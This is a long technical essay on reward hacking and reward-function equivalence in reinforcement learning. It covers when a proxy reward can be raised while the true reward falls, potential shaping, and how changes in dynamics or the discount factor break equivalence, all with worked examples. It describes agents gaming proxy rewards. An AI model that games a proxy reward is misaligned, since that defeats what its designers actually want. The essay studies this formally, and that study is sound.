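A designer who cannot write down the reward they care about may train an agent on a substitute, called a proxy. The agent can then do better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward, which is known as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* which pairs of rewards make this impossible.

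They define two rewards as hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value of one while lowering the value of the other. Rewards that order policies the same way are unhackable. A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every reward, because it gives every policy the same value. Unhackability is therefore not transitive, as two rewards can be hackable with respect to each other even though each is unhackable with respect to the zero reward.

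This is a weaker requirement than sharing an ordering, because two policies may tie under one reward but not the other. However, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies, including randomised ones, any two non-trivial rewards that don't share an ordering are hackable. This rules out useful proxies that miss some distinctions but never reverse a comparison. The proof above shows why, since moving along v raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

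According to the abstract of their paper, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out pairs that rank every policy the same way, which the paper itself treats as unhackable. Skalse and Abate include both cases when they summarise the result.

For example, suppose the base reward is the true reward and the version with 1.5 for direct is the proxy. If an agent switches from direct to a mixture that takes via 45% of the time and slip 55%, its value under the proxy rises from 1.5 to 1.9, but its true value falls from 2 to 1.9.

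Even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, a change that improves the proxy value can lower the true value. An agent that takes via 98% of the time and direct 2% falls 0.03 short of the best value under the proxy and 0.02 short under the true reward. If it switches to via 98.75% of the time and slip 1.25%, it falls 0.025 short under both, so it gains 0.005 of proxy value and loses 0.005 of true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that the same holds however close to optimal the policies must be, as long as some shortfall is allowed.

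The theorem guarantees that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that the harm is large or that training would lead to it. With this proxy, no switch that improves the proxy value can lower the true value by as much as 0.5, a quarter of its full range, and the losses shrink as the policies approach the optimum. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict.

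Skalse, Howe and colleagues chose a strict definition to avoid assuming anything about the path that training takes through the possible policies. They argue that researchers understand optimisation in deep reinforcement learning poorly, and that its results are often random and suboptimal. They conclude that it may be better to treat a learned reward as an aid to training than as a specification to optimise, but accept that their cautious definitions weaken this conclusion. This caveat seems right, since a proxy that is hackable only by tiny amounts could be adequate in practice.

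### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if we compare only a finite number of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, with 1 each, is unhackable if we consider only the eight deterministic choices of rooms. Switching to a choice with a higher proxy reward gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true reward is at worst equal.

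A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward. So whether a proxy can safely leave out part of the true reward depends on how much it leaves out relative to what it keeps.

Even the proxy with two rooms is hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. If it switches to cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise doing nothing, it gets 0.5 on average under both. The switch therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

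Something similar is possible in the running example if we consider only the deterministic policies, which form a finite set. If we gradually lower the reward for direct from 2, their order stays the same until the reward reaches 1, where direct ties with slip. The new reward is then neither trivial nor equivalent to the base reward, but it reverses no comparison between deterministic policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a reward a simplification of the original. A simplification turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no preference.

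Simplification is a more demanding condition than unhackability. Suppose the policy set also includes the even mixture of via and slip, which ties with direct under the base reward. A simplification must keep this tie, so direct has to stay halfway between via and slip. If any two of the three values become equal, all three do, and the reward is trivial. The base reward therefore has no non-trivial simplification on the larger set. But it is still unhackable with respect to the version with 1.5 for direct, which isn't equivalent to it, because that version breaks the tie but reverses no strict preference.

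Skalse, Howe and colleagues state that every finite set of policies has a non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards whose orderings differ. The general argument changes a reward continuously into its negative. Every strict preference must eventually reverse, and with finitely many policies we can stop before the first reversal, when at least one pair of policies is tied. The claim is slightly too broad, because with only two policies a non-trivial reward must prefer one of them, so any two such rewards either agree completely or are hackable. The argument works when the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one line, because the reward can then be changed into its negative without passing through a trivial reward.

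A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, proves that an estimated reward and the true reward are unhackable relative to a set containing only a reference policy and an optimal policy for the estimate. Moving from the reference policy to the estimate's optimal policy therefore cannot raise the estimated value while lowering the true value. This guarantee doesn't cover the policies that a training algorithm produces along the way.

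## Which rewards agree under all transition dynamics?

Successor redistribution, one of the three changes that preserve the policy ordering in a single environment, can stop preserving it when the transition probabilities change. For example, the redistributed version of the base reward gives 9 when slip lands in End and −10 when it lands in Middle. If slip always landed in Middle, it would be worth −10 + 3 = −7 under this version but 2 under the base reward.

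By contrast, potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the policy ordering under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. For some meanings of "agree", but not all, two rewards agree under all dynamics exactly when these two changes turn one into the other.

### Why potential shaping is always safe

Write F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the term that potential shaping adds. Along a trajectory these terms telescope, meaning that they cancel as they did in a single environment. Over the first three steps they come to

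[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After T steps, the discounted shaping terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With finitely many states, the first term shrinks to 0 as T increases, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

This calculation uses no transition probabilities, so it applies to every trajectory, including those that are impossible in the present environment. All policies that start from s₀ therefore lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), under any dynamics. For example, suppose the potential is 6 for Start, 20 for Middle and 0 for End, and slip always lands in Middle. Then via, direct and slip are worth 3, 2 and 2 under the base reward, and −3, −4 and −4 under the shaped reward.

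Potential shaping also fixes the problem in the earlier example, where an agent collects more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. In the lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, the states on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2, as before, but a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. A step forward and a step back therefore add up to −2, the same as without shaping.

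Rewards that differ only by potential shaping can differ in how quickly an algorithm learns from them. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated each state's value roughly as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used this as the potential. They report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time.

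The calculation has two conditions. One concerns programs that stop counting rewards when the agent reaches a terminal state. Suppose Φ is 8 in End and 0 elsewhere. The shaping adds 4 to every move into End and −4 to every later step there. If the program stops counting on arrival, direct is worth 2 + 4 = 6 and via is worth 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 5, so direct becomes optimal. If the program keeps counting, the later steps are worth −8 in total, measured from arrival in End, and the values return to 2 for direct and 3 for via. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring Φ to be 0 in all terminal states.

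Φ must also be bounded, which matters only with infinitely many states. Jenner and colleagues describe an agent that can walk away from 0 along either of two endless branches, neither of which has any reward. With γ = 0.5, potentials of 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on along one branch, and 0 elsewhere, add exactly 1 to every step on that branch. Shaping therefore raises its return from 0 to 2, making it better than the other branch. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not go to 0 along this branch because Φ grows as fast as γᵀ shrinks.

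### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any F that isn't potential shaping, there is some reward R and some transition dynamics for which R and R + F have different optimal policies. F may still leave the optimal policies unchanged for a particular reward in a particular environment.

Lowering the reward for direct from 2 to 0.5 amounts to adding an F of −1.5 for that transition and 0 for all others. This isn't potential shaping, but it leaves the optimal policies of the base reward unchanged in the original environment. Both of the theorem's "somes" are easy to find, however:

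- If via also led to End, where it earns nothing, direct would be optimal under the base reward with a value of 2. After adding F, slip would be optimal with a value of 1.
- If the reward were 0 everywhere, all actions would be optimal. After adding F, direct would no longer be optimal in Start, even in the original environment.

Jenner and colleagues show that we only need to test F on the zero reward. All policies are optimal under the zero reward, so if F is safe, all policies must also be optimal under F alone, whatever the dynamics. F then gives every policy the same value in any given environment, so adding it to another reward shifts all policy values equally. F therefore preserves the whole policy ordering of every reward, although the definition of "safe" covers only optimal policies.

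This test leads to a short proof of the converse. Suppose F passes it, let the agent have some chance of starting in every state, and choose dynamics in which every action has a certain outcome. All policies have the same value under F, so each state s has a single value V(s), and every transition that can occur satisfies

F(s,a,s′) = V(s) − γV(s′).

We now redirect one action in one state to a different next state. Policies that never take this action there keep their old values, and all other policies must have the same values, so V doesn't change and the redirected transition must satisfy the same equation. We can reach every transition by redirecting one action at a time, so F is potential shaping with Φ = −V.

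The proof needs at least two actions in any state that has more than one possible next state. If every state had only one action, there would be only one policy, so any F would preserve the optimal policy.

The version by Ng and colleagues covers a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead to any state. Designers usually know more. In a grid, for example, they may not know where the walls are, but they know the agent can't jump to a distant square. Jenner and colleagues show that this extra knowledge often doesn't make any other changes safe. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition as long as the allowed transitions have "distinguishing actions": whenever the agent might move from a state to either of two others, one action might lead to the first and a different action might lead to the second. They prove this by comparing the returns of two trajectories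 from the same state. The redirecting argument above seems to work under a slightly weaker condition, because the second action can lead anywhere.

The three-state example has distinguishing actions, since direct leads to End, via leads to Middle, and the other states each have only one possible next state. Suppose a designer knows this but not how likely slip is to land in Middle. The only safe additions are then potential shaping, so F must add the same amount for slipping into End as for going there directly. If the designer learns that the probability is 1/2, only the average addition for slip matters, so adding 9 to one of slip's outcomes and subtracting 9 from the other becomes safe.

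What we know about the dynamics greatly affects how many dimensions of reward matter to the policy ordering. In the example, 21 of the 27 dimensions have no effect on the ordering under the original environment's dynamics. If any action might lead to any state, only the 3 dimensions of potential shaping have no effect.

Jenner and colleagues also give a test for potential shaping that doesn't require finding Φ. It compares the discounted totals of F along pairs of two-step trajectories with the same first and last states. If the totals are equal for every such pair, F is potential shaping, provided that any two transitions out of a state can continue to a common state. With potentials of 6, 20 and 0 at Start, Middle and End, for example, going from Start through Middle to End adds 4 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6, and going from Start to End and staying there adds −6 + 0.5 × 0 = −6. For the F that lowers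 direct, the totals are 0 and −1.5, so it is not potential shaping.

### One change for every reward, or one pair of rewards

The theorem describes changes that preserve the optimal policies of every reward under all dynamics, but it doesn't always determine whether two particular rewards, R₁ and R₂, have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. If R₂ − R₁ isn't potential shaping, adding it to some reward changes the optimal policies under some dynamics, but that reward need not be R₁, as the earlier example of a reward and its double shows.

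In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider rewards that depend only on the state. They call two such rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for every set of actions, every transition dynamics and every discount factor. They show that this holds exactly when one reward can be obtained from the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation). For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1.

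*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same term for a stricter condition, in which two rewards must still have the same optimal policies after we add any third reward to both. Two rewards meet this condition only if they differ by a constant. Suppose one reward gives 1 for arriving in state A, and its double gives 2. If a new task adds 1.5 to both for arriving in state B, an agent that chooses once between A and B should go to B under the original reward but to A under the doubled one.

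Neither result mentions potential shaping, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on two states unless Φ is constant. For rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state, a pair can agree in more ways. With γ fixed, and with some chance of starting in every state, there are at least three conditions to separate:

- The two rewards rank all lotteries over trajectories from each state the same way.
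- The two rewards give the same policy ordering under every dynamics.
- The two rewards have the same optimal policies under every dynamics.

Each condition implies the ones after it, but none of the reverse implications holds.

### Agreement on all lotteries

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards agree on all lotteries over trajectories from each state if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. The other meanings of "agree" do not guarantee that the rewards are related in this way.

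The telescoping sum gives one direction. For the other, fix a state s. The argument that turned a ranking of policies into a scale works here too, with trajectories in place of policies and lotteries between the best and worst trajectory in place of randomised policies. It shows that the returns satisfy

G₂ = c·G₁ + b(s)

for every trajectory from s, where c is positive. The constant b(s) can differ between states. The factor c can be the same for all of them, because a trajectory from s can move to any other state, and the rest of it must then scale by the same factor.

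Skalse and Abate take the last step from separate results about returns, but we can also do it directly. Consider a trajectory that begins with the transition (s,a,s′) and call the rest of it ξ. Writing its return under R₂ in two ways gives

R₂(s,a,s′) + γ[c·G₁(ξ) + b(s′)] = c·[R₁(s,a,s′) + γG₁(ξ)] + b(s).

The terms with G₁(ξ) cancel, which leaves

R₂(s,a,s′) = c·R₁(s,a,s′) + b(s) − γb(s′).

This is scaling by c followed by potential shaping with Φ = −b.

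Skalse and Abate compare this to expected utility, where two utility functions rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way exactly when they differ by a positive affine transformation. Here the outcomes are whole trajectories and the return is the utility. The condition is demanding because it requires two rewards to agree even on lotteries that no policy can produce under any dynamics. It may therefore treat two rewards as different even though they lead to the same decisions in every environment.

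### The same ordering under every dynamics

Skalse and Abate give a pair of rewards that shows this. The only non-zero rewards are for taking action a₁ in state s₁:

| Transition | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁, back to s₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| s₁, a₁, to s₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| every other transition | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a₁ keeps the agent in s₁ and q the probability that it leads to s₂. Let N(π) be the discounted expected number of times that policy π takes a₁ in s₁. All reward comes from these occasions, so

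J₁(π) = (p + 0.5q)·N(π)

J₂(π) = (0.5p + q)·N(π)

If p or q is above 0, both factors are positive, and both rewards rank policies by N(π). If p and q are both 0, every policy has value 0 under both rewards. The two rewards therefore give the same policy ordering under all dynamics.

The two rewards still don't differ by potential shaping and scaling. To see what separates them, let γ be 0.1 and compare two environments, in both of which the agent starts in s₁ and always takes a₁. In the first, a₁ always keeps the agent in s₁. In the second, a₁ always leads to s₂, which the agent never leaves. The values are:

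| Environment | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| agent stays in s₁ | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 |
| agent moves to s₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

Someone who could choose the environment should choose the first under R₁ and the second under R₂. An agent choosing only a policy can't make this choice, because each environment fixes the outcome probabilities of taking a₁ in s₁. Lotteries over trajectories can vary these probabilities, so preferences over lotteries distinguish the two rewards.

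This is possible because the factor that relates J₂ to J₁ depends on the environment. It is (0.5p + q)/(p + 0.5q), which is 0.5 when a₁ always stays and 2 when it always leads to s₂. The two rewards order policies the same way in each environment as long as the factor is positive there, but they agree on lotteries only if the factor is the same in every environment.

The example works only while all the reward comes from one action in one state, because a second source of reward makes the size of the first one matter. Suppose another action in s₁, a₂, earns 0.75 under both rewards, whichever state comes next. In an environment where both actions lead to s₂ and nothing earns reward there, a₁ is worth less than a₂ under R₁ (0.5 against 0.75) but more under R₂ (1 against 0.75). This suggests that pairs like the one Skalse and Abate found are rare, but it doesn't prove it.

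Skalse and Abate did not characterise the pairs of rewards that have the same ordering under every dynamics, and say that this would require more careful analysis of how changing the transition function affects the ordering. The question still seems to be open. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) studies the reverse question, treating two transition functions as equivalent if they give the same optimal actions in every state for every reward. It defines this equivalence separately for rewards that depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the whole transition.

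### The same optimal policies under every dynamics

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies under all transition dynamics and still order policies differently. Let γ = 0.1, and let one state s have three actions with the following rewards, which don't depend on the next state. All other rewards are 0.

| Action in s | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 3 |
| second | 2 | 1 |
| third | 1 | 2 |

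The first action is worth at least 3, because no reward is negative. No state can be worth more than 3/(1 − 0.1) = 3.33, the value of receiving reward 3 at every step, so the other two actions are worth at most 2 + 0.1 × 3.33 = 2.33. The first action is therefore the only optimal one in s, under both rewards and any dynamics.

The first action is always best in s and earns the same reward under R₁ and R₂, so every state has the same optimal value under both. Actions outside s earn nothing, so their values depend only on the optimal values of the states they lead to. This means the optimal actions outside s must also match. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies under every dynamics at this discount factor.

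But R₁ and R₂ rank the second and third actions in opposite orders. If all three actions lead to a state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward, they are worth 3, 2 and 1 under R₁ and 3, 1 and 2 under R₂. So a policy that always takes the second action is better under R₁ than one that always takes the third, but worse under R₂.

R₁ and R₂ order policies differently in every environment where the agent can reach s. Two rewards with the same ordering must have gaps in the same proportions, but the third action always has the larger gap under R₁, and the second always has the larger gap under R₂. The dynamics cannot change this because the future contributes at most 0.33 to an action's value, which is too little to close the difference of 1 between the second and third rewards.

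These numbers work only for small γ, but for any γ below 1, replacing the 3 with a number greater than 2/(1 − γ) makes the first action optimal under all dynamics.

This is consistent with the theorem by Ng and colleagues. The difference between the two rewards is −1 for the second action and +1 for the third, which isn't potential shaping. Adding it to the zero reward would make the third action the only optimal one in some environments. Adding it to R₁ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the first action always earns enough to outweigh it. Preserving the optimal policies under all dynamics also preserves the ordering when the same addition must work for every reward, but not necessarily when only a single pair of rewards is compared.

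The example relies on rewards that depend on the action. Changing the dynamics can send the agent to any state, but the first action still earns 3. If the environment could remove that action, the second would be best under R₁ and the third under R₂ whenever the remaining actions lead to the same state.

When rewards depend only on the state where the agent arrives, as in the setting of Amin and Singh, nothing can hide in this way. Suppose every state offers the same two actions. One always leads to state y, and the other leads to x with probability p and to z otherwise. The agent faces the same options wherever it lands, so the choice affects only the next reward, and the first action is optimal exactly when

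R(y) ≥ p·R(x) + (1 − p)·R(z).

By varying the states and p, we can learn where R(y) lies between R(x) and R(z) from the optimal policies alone. This fixes the reward up to a positive affine transformation, even with only two actions and one discount factor. Such a transformation also preserves the ranking of all lotteries over trajectories, so the three conditions are equivalent for rewards of this kind.

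An agent that sometimes takes suboptimal actions can behave differently under two rewards even when an optimal agent would not. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, known as entropy regularisation. Such an agent takes better actions more often but still takes every action some of the time. If the bonus has weight 1 and all three actions in s lead to the same place, the agent chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time under R₁ but 67%, 9% and 24% under R₂. Its behaviour in a single environment is therefore enough to distinguish these two rewards, whereas an optimal agent would behave identically under them in all environments.

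The same paper shows that observing such an agent in two environments typically determines the reward up to a constant, if the environments' transitions or discount factors differ enough. This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, observing any number of environments with the same discount factor cannot reveal potential shaping, because shaping changes all returns from a given state by the same amount.

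### Which notion implies which

With γ fixed and every state a possible starting point, the notions for one environment and for all dynamics are related as follows.

| Two rewards agree on | They must also agree on | They can still disagree on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| all lotteries over trajectories from each state | everything in the rows below | nothing in the rows below | |
| the policy ordering under every dynamics | optimal policies under every dynamics | lotteries over trajectories | R₁ and R₂ with 1 and 0.5 swapped |
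| optimal policies under every dynamics | optimal policies in each environment | the policy ordering, even in one environment | 3, 2, 1 against 3, 1, 2 |
| the policy ordering in one environment | optimal policies in that environment | optimal policies under other dynamics | averaging the two rewards for slip |
| optimal policies in one environment | nothing in the rows above | the policy ordering in that environment | lowering direct to 0.5 |

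The third and fourth rows are independent, as their examples show. Equivalence "under all dynamics" is therefore stricter than sharing a policy ordering in one environment only if it refers to orderings or lotteries. If it refers to optimal policies, as in Jenner and colleagues' informal definition, equivalent rewards need not rank suboptimal policies the same way.

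## What happens to equivalence when the discount factor changes?

Potential shaping preserves the policy ordering under any transition dynamics, but the term it adds, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends on the discount factor γ. If an agent uses the shaped reward with a different discount factor, the added terms no longer cancel.

For example, shape the base reward for γ = 0.5 with a potential of 10 in Middle and 0 elsewhere. Every move into Middle then earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 more, and leaving Middle for End earns 10 less. Via now pays 5 and then −4, instead of 0 and then 6. The values are:

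| Action in Start | Base, γ = 0.5 | Shaped, γ = 0.5 | Base, γ = 0.9 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| via | 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| direct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| slip | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The two rewards agree completely at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, via is by far the best action under the base reward, but direct is best under the shaped reward.

To see what goes wrong, suppose we shape a reward for the discount factor γ₀ and the agent uses γ. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms add up to

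Σ γᵗ[γ₀Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₀ − γ)·Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁).

When γ = γ₀, only −Φ(s₀) remains, as before. Otherwise the shaping acts as an extra reward of (γ₀ − γ)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters a state s′. In the example, this reward is (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 = −4 for entering Middle. It lowers via from 5.4 to 1.4 and lowers slip by half as much, because slip reaches Middle half the time. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state environment to explain the problem, in which the agent can go straight to the last state or pass through another first.

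The two rewards still have the same optimal policies after some changes of γ. Via is worth 6γ under the base reward and 5 − 4γ under the shaped one, while direct is always worth 2. Via is therefore optimal under the base reward when γ is above 1/3, and under the shaped reward when γ is below 3/4. Between these values, via is optimal under both rewards.

The policy ordering is more sensitive to γ. At γ = 0.6, a coin toss between via and slip is worth more than direct under the base reward (2.45) but less than direct under the shaped reward (1.7). The two rewards order all policies the same way only at γ = 0.5.

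### Does a small change of γ matter?

A larger potential makes the problem appear after a smaller change in γ. If Φ(Middle) is 1,000 instead of 10, direct becomes optimal under the shaped reward when γ rises just above 0.501. We can make any change in γ harmful in this way, however small, by choosing a large enough potential.

Skalse and Abate prove this generally in Theorem 54 of their 2024 article. Anything computed from a reward that stays the same under potential shaping with γ₁, such as the reward's optimal policies or its policy ordering at γ₁, is not enough to determine the optimal policies at a different discount factor γ₂. This holds as long as actions affect transitions, meaning that at least one state has two actions with different probabilities for the next state. In their next theorem, they prove that the resulting disagreement can be as large as their measure of distance between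 rewards allows.

The zero reward shows why the theorem holds. If we shape it for γ₁ and use the result at γ₂, it ranks policies the same way as a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′. We can give this reward any value in each state by choosing Φ. So if two actions in some state lead to the next states with different probabilities, we can choose Φ to make one action better than the other. But under the zero reward, every action is optimal at any discount factor.

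The condition on actions is necessary. If actions never affect where the agent goes, it never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, so the best action is always the one with the highest expected immediate reward. The ranking of suboptimal policies can still depend on γ, because mistakes in states that the agent reaches later matter more when γ is higher. But if two rewards order policies the same way as each other at one discount factor, they also do so at every other, because the terms left over from shaping are the same for all policies.

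Theorem 54 is a worst-case result about all rewards, but a particular pair of rewards with the same optimal policies will usually still share them after some change of γ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies rewards that depend only on the state, and shows that the optimal policies of a single reward can change only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1. If we draw such a reward at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that its optimal policies change exactly at a discount factor chosen in advance is 0. So if two rewards drawn this way have the same optimal policies at that discount factor, they will almost certainly still agree after a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the rewards, and with a large potential it may have to be close to zero.

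Some rewards have the same optimal policies at every γ. Turner shows that this is true of a reward for being in one particular state of a deterministic environment, because the best plan is always to reach that state, and return to it, as quickly as possible. When outcomes are random, the optimal policies can depend on γ. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of reaching the state in one step and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it in two steps, and the agent stays there once it arrives. The first action is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5.

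Another way to avoid the problem is to consider fewer rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that if we allow only rewards that are nonzero on only a single transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping, so the theorem doesn't apply. This helps only if the true reward is of that kind. Restricting rewards to functions of state and action is not enough. For example, we can replace the shaped rewards for slip, 0 and 4, with their average of 2. The resulting reward depends only on state and action, but it has the same values as the shaped reward at both discount factors, so it still goes wrong at γ = 0.9.

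### Which changes are safe at every discount factor?

Suppose we want one fixed change that preserves the optimal policies of every reward, under all dynamics, at both γ and γ′. The change may multiply the reward by a positive constant and add a term F(s,a,s′). By the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, F must be potential shaping at each discount factor, though the potentials can differ. If we call them Φ and Ψ, then for all states s and s′,

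γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = γ′Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s).

Moving the terms in s′ to one side gives

γΦ(s′) − γ′Ψ(s′) = Φ(s) − Ψ(s).

The left side depends only on s′ and the right side only on s, so both must equal some constant k. The right side then gives Ψ = Φ − k in every state. Substituting this into the left side gives

(γ − γ′)Φ = k(1 − γ′),

so Φ has the same value in every state, and F is a constant. The change must therefore be a positive affine transformation. Requiring the change to work at just two discount factors is enough to rule out everything else.

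Adding a constant to every reward still preserves equivalence when the discount factor changes, because a different potential produces the same constant at each discount factor. For example, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −2 in every state when γ = 0.5, and −10 when γ = 0.9.

Whether to hold γ fixed is an important choice in any definition of equivalence. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. The definition fixes the states, actions and discount factor but allows any dynamics and starting distribution. This is because someone learning a reward typically knows the first three exactly, but can learn about the dynamics only by interacting with the environment. Fixing γ seems reasonable when the designer chooses it, but less so when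 the reward is learned from observing a person whose discount factor is unknown.

The derivation also assumes that any state might follow any other. If we know some transitions are impossible, other changes can be safe. In the example, no policy returns to Start, so subtracting 5 from every reward for leaving Start lowers every policy's value by 5 at any discount factor.

### Pairs of rewards that agree at every γ

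Two particular rewards can agree at every discount factor without differing by a positive affine transformation. Let h give a number to each state, and compare a reward that pays h(s) when the agent leaves s with one that pays h(s′) when the agent arrives in s′. Their returns are

G₁ = h(s₀) + γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂) + …

G₂ = h(s₁) + γh(s₂) + γ²h(s₃) + …

so G₂ = (G₁ − h(s₀))/γ. All trajectories from s₀ have the same h(s₀), and γ is positive. The two rewards therefore rank all policies, and even all lotteries over trajectories from each state, the same way at every γ and under all dynamics.

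For example, suppose h is 6 in Middle and 0 elsewhere. If the agent receives the 6 on leaving Middle, via, slip and direct are worth 5.4, 2.7 and 0 at γ = 0.9, and 3, 1.5 and 0 at γ = 0.5. If it receives the 6 on arrival, they are worth 6, 3 and 0 at both discount factors.

This doesn't contradict the previous result, because the factor relating the two rewards is 1/γ, which changes with the discount factor. Only certain rewards allow this. If R₁ and R₂ rank all lotteries the same way at both γ and γ′, then

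R₂ = c·R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = c′·R₁ + γ′Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s).

If c = c′, the earlier argument applies and the rewards differ by a positive affine transformation. If c ≠ c′, solving for R₁ shows that it must have the form f(s′) + g(s), a function of the next state plus a function of the current state. The base reward does not have this form, because moving from Start to End gives a reward of 2 under direct but can give 0 under slip, so this case is ruled out. Any reward that ranks all lotteries the same way as the base reward at two discount factors is therefore a positive affine transformation of it.

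Even rewards of the form f(s′) + g(s) can agree at two discount factors and disagree between them. Suppose arriving in state x pays 9 and leaving it costs 10, while arriving in state y costs 5 and leaving it pays 10. No other state pays anything. Measured at arrival, a one-step visit to x is worth 9 − 10γ and a visit to y is worth −5 + 10γ. Now take a second reward that doubles both payments for y:

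| Discount factor | Visit to x, both rewards | Visit to y, first reward | Visit to y, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

At a discount factor of 0.5 only visits to x matter, and at 0.9 only visits to y matter, so the two rewards agree on how to rank everything at each of these values. But at 0.7, an agent choosing between one visit to x and one visit to y would be indifferent under the first reward and would choose y under the second.

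Under weaker kinds of agreement, other pairs of rewards also count as equivalent. The two rewards from the previous section with 1 and 0.5 swapped give the same policy ordering under every dynamics, and the argument works at any γ. They do not have the form f(s′) + g(s), but they also rank lotteries differently.

By contrast, a reward function that assigns 3, 2 and 1 to three actions and one that assigns them 3, 1 and 2 have the same optimal policies under every dynamics only when γ is small. Suppose γ = 0.9, the first action leads to a state where the agent receives no further reward, and the other two leave the agent where it is. Always taking the second action under the first reward function, or the third under the other, earns 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20. Taking the first action earns only 3 in total, so the two reward functions have different optimal policies.

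### Adding a constant when episodes end

Adding a constant to the reward preserves equivalence at every γ only if the agent receives the constant forever. But many reinforcement learning tasks consist of episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. If episodes can have different lengths, the constant changes the agent's incentive to finish early.

If we subtract 4 from every reward in the example at γ = 0.5 and stop counting when the agent reaches End, Direct becomes optimal because it incurs the penalty only once. Direct takes one step and is worth 2 − 4 = −2. Via takes two steps and is worth −4 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = −3.

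If the program kept subtracting 4 at each step in End, every policy would lose 8 in total, and via would again be best, at −5 against −6 for direct. A program that stops at End can get the same result by subtracting a further 4 on arrival. This extra 4 is the discounted total of the missing penalties, 0.5 × 8, so the correction depends on γ.

The telescoping sum accounts for the difference. Subtracting 4 at every step is shaping with a potential of 8 in every state, so over T steps it changes the return by 8γᵀ − 8. This is 8 × 0.5 − 8 = −4 for direct and 8 × 0.25 − 8 = −6 for via. If all episodes had the same length, every policy's return would change by the same amount and the policy ordering would stay the same.

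Smaller constants can preserve the optimal policies but still change the policy ordering. With a constant c added until the agent reaches End, direct is worth 2 + c, via 3 + 1.5c and slip 1 + 1.25c. Direct is worth more than via only when c is below −2, but its value is halfway between those of via and slip only when c is 0. A positive constant can also reorder the actions, since slip is worth more than direct when c is above 4.

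Without discounting, a constant cannot be added to the reward when trajectories never end, because, as Gleave and colleagues note, it makes the values infinite. Adding a constant is also no longer a case of potential shaping, because the shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is 0 when Φ is the same in every state.

### Carrying the optimal policies to a new discount factor

Turner shows that if the discount factor γ changes to any other value between 0 and 1, one can build a new reward that keeps the same set of optimal policies.

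One way to do this starts from V, the optimal value function of the original reward R at γ. For a new discount factor γ′, add (γ − γ′)V(s′) to the reward. The value of taking action a in state s is then

E[R(s,a,S′) + (γ − γ′)V(S′) + γ′V(S′)] = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)],

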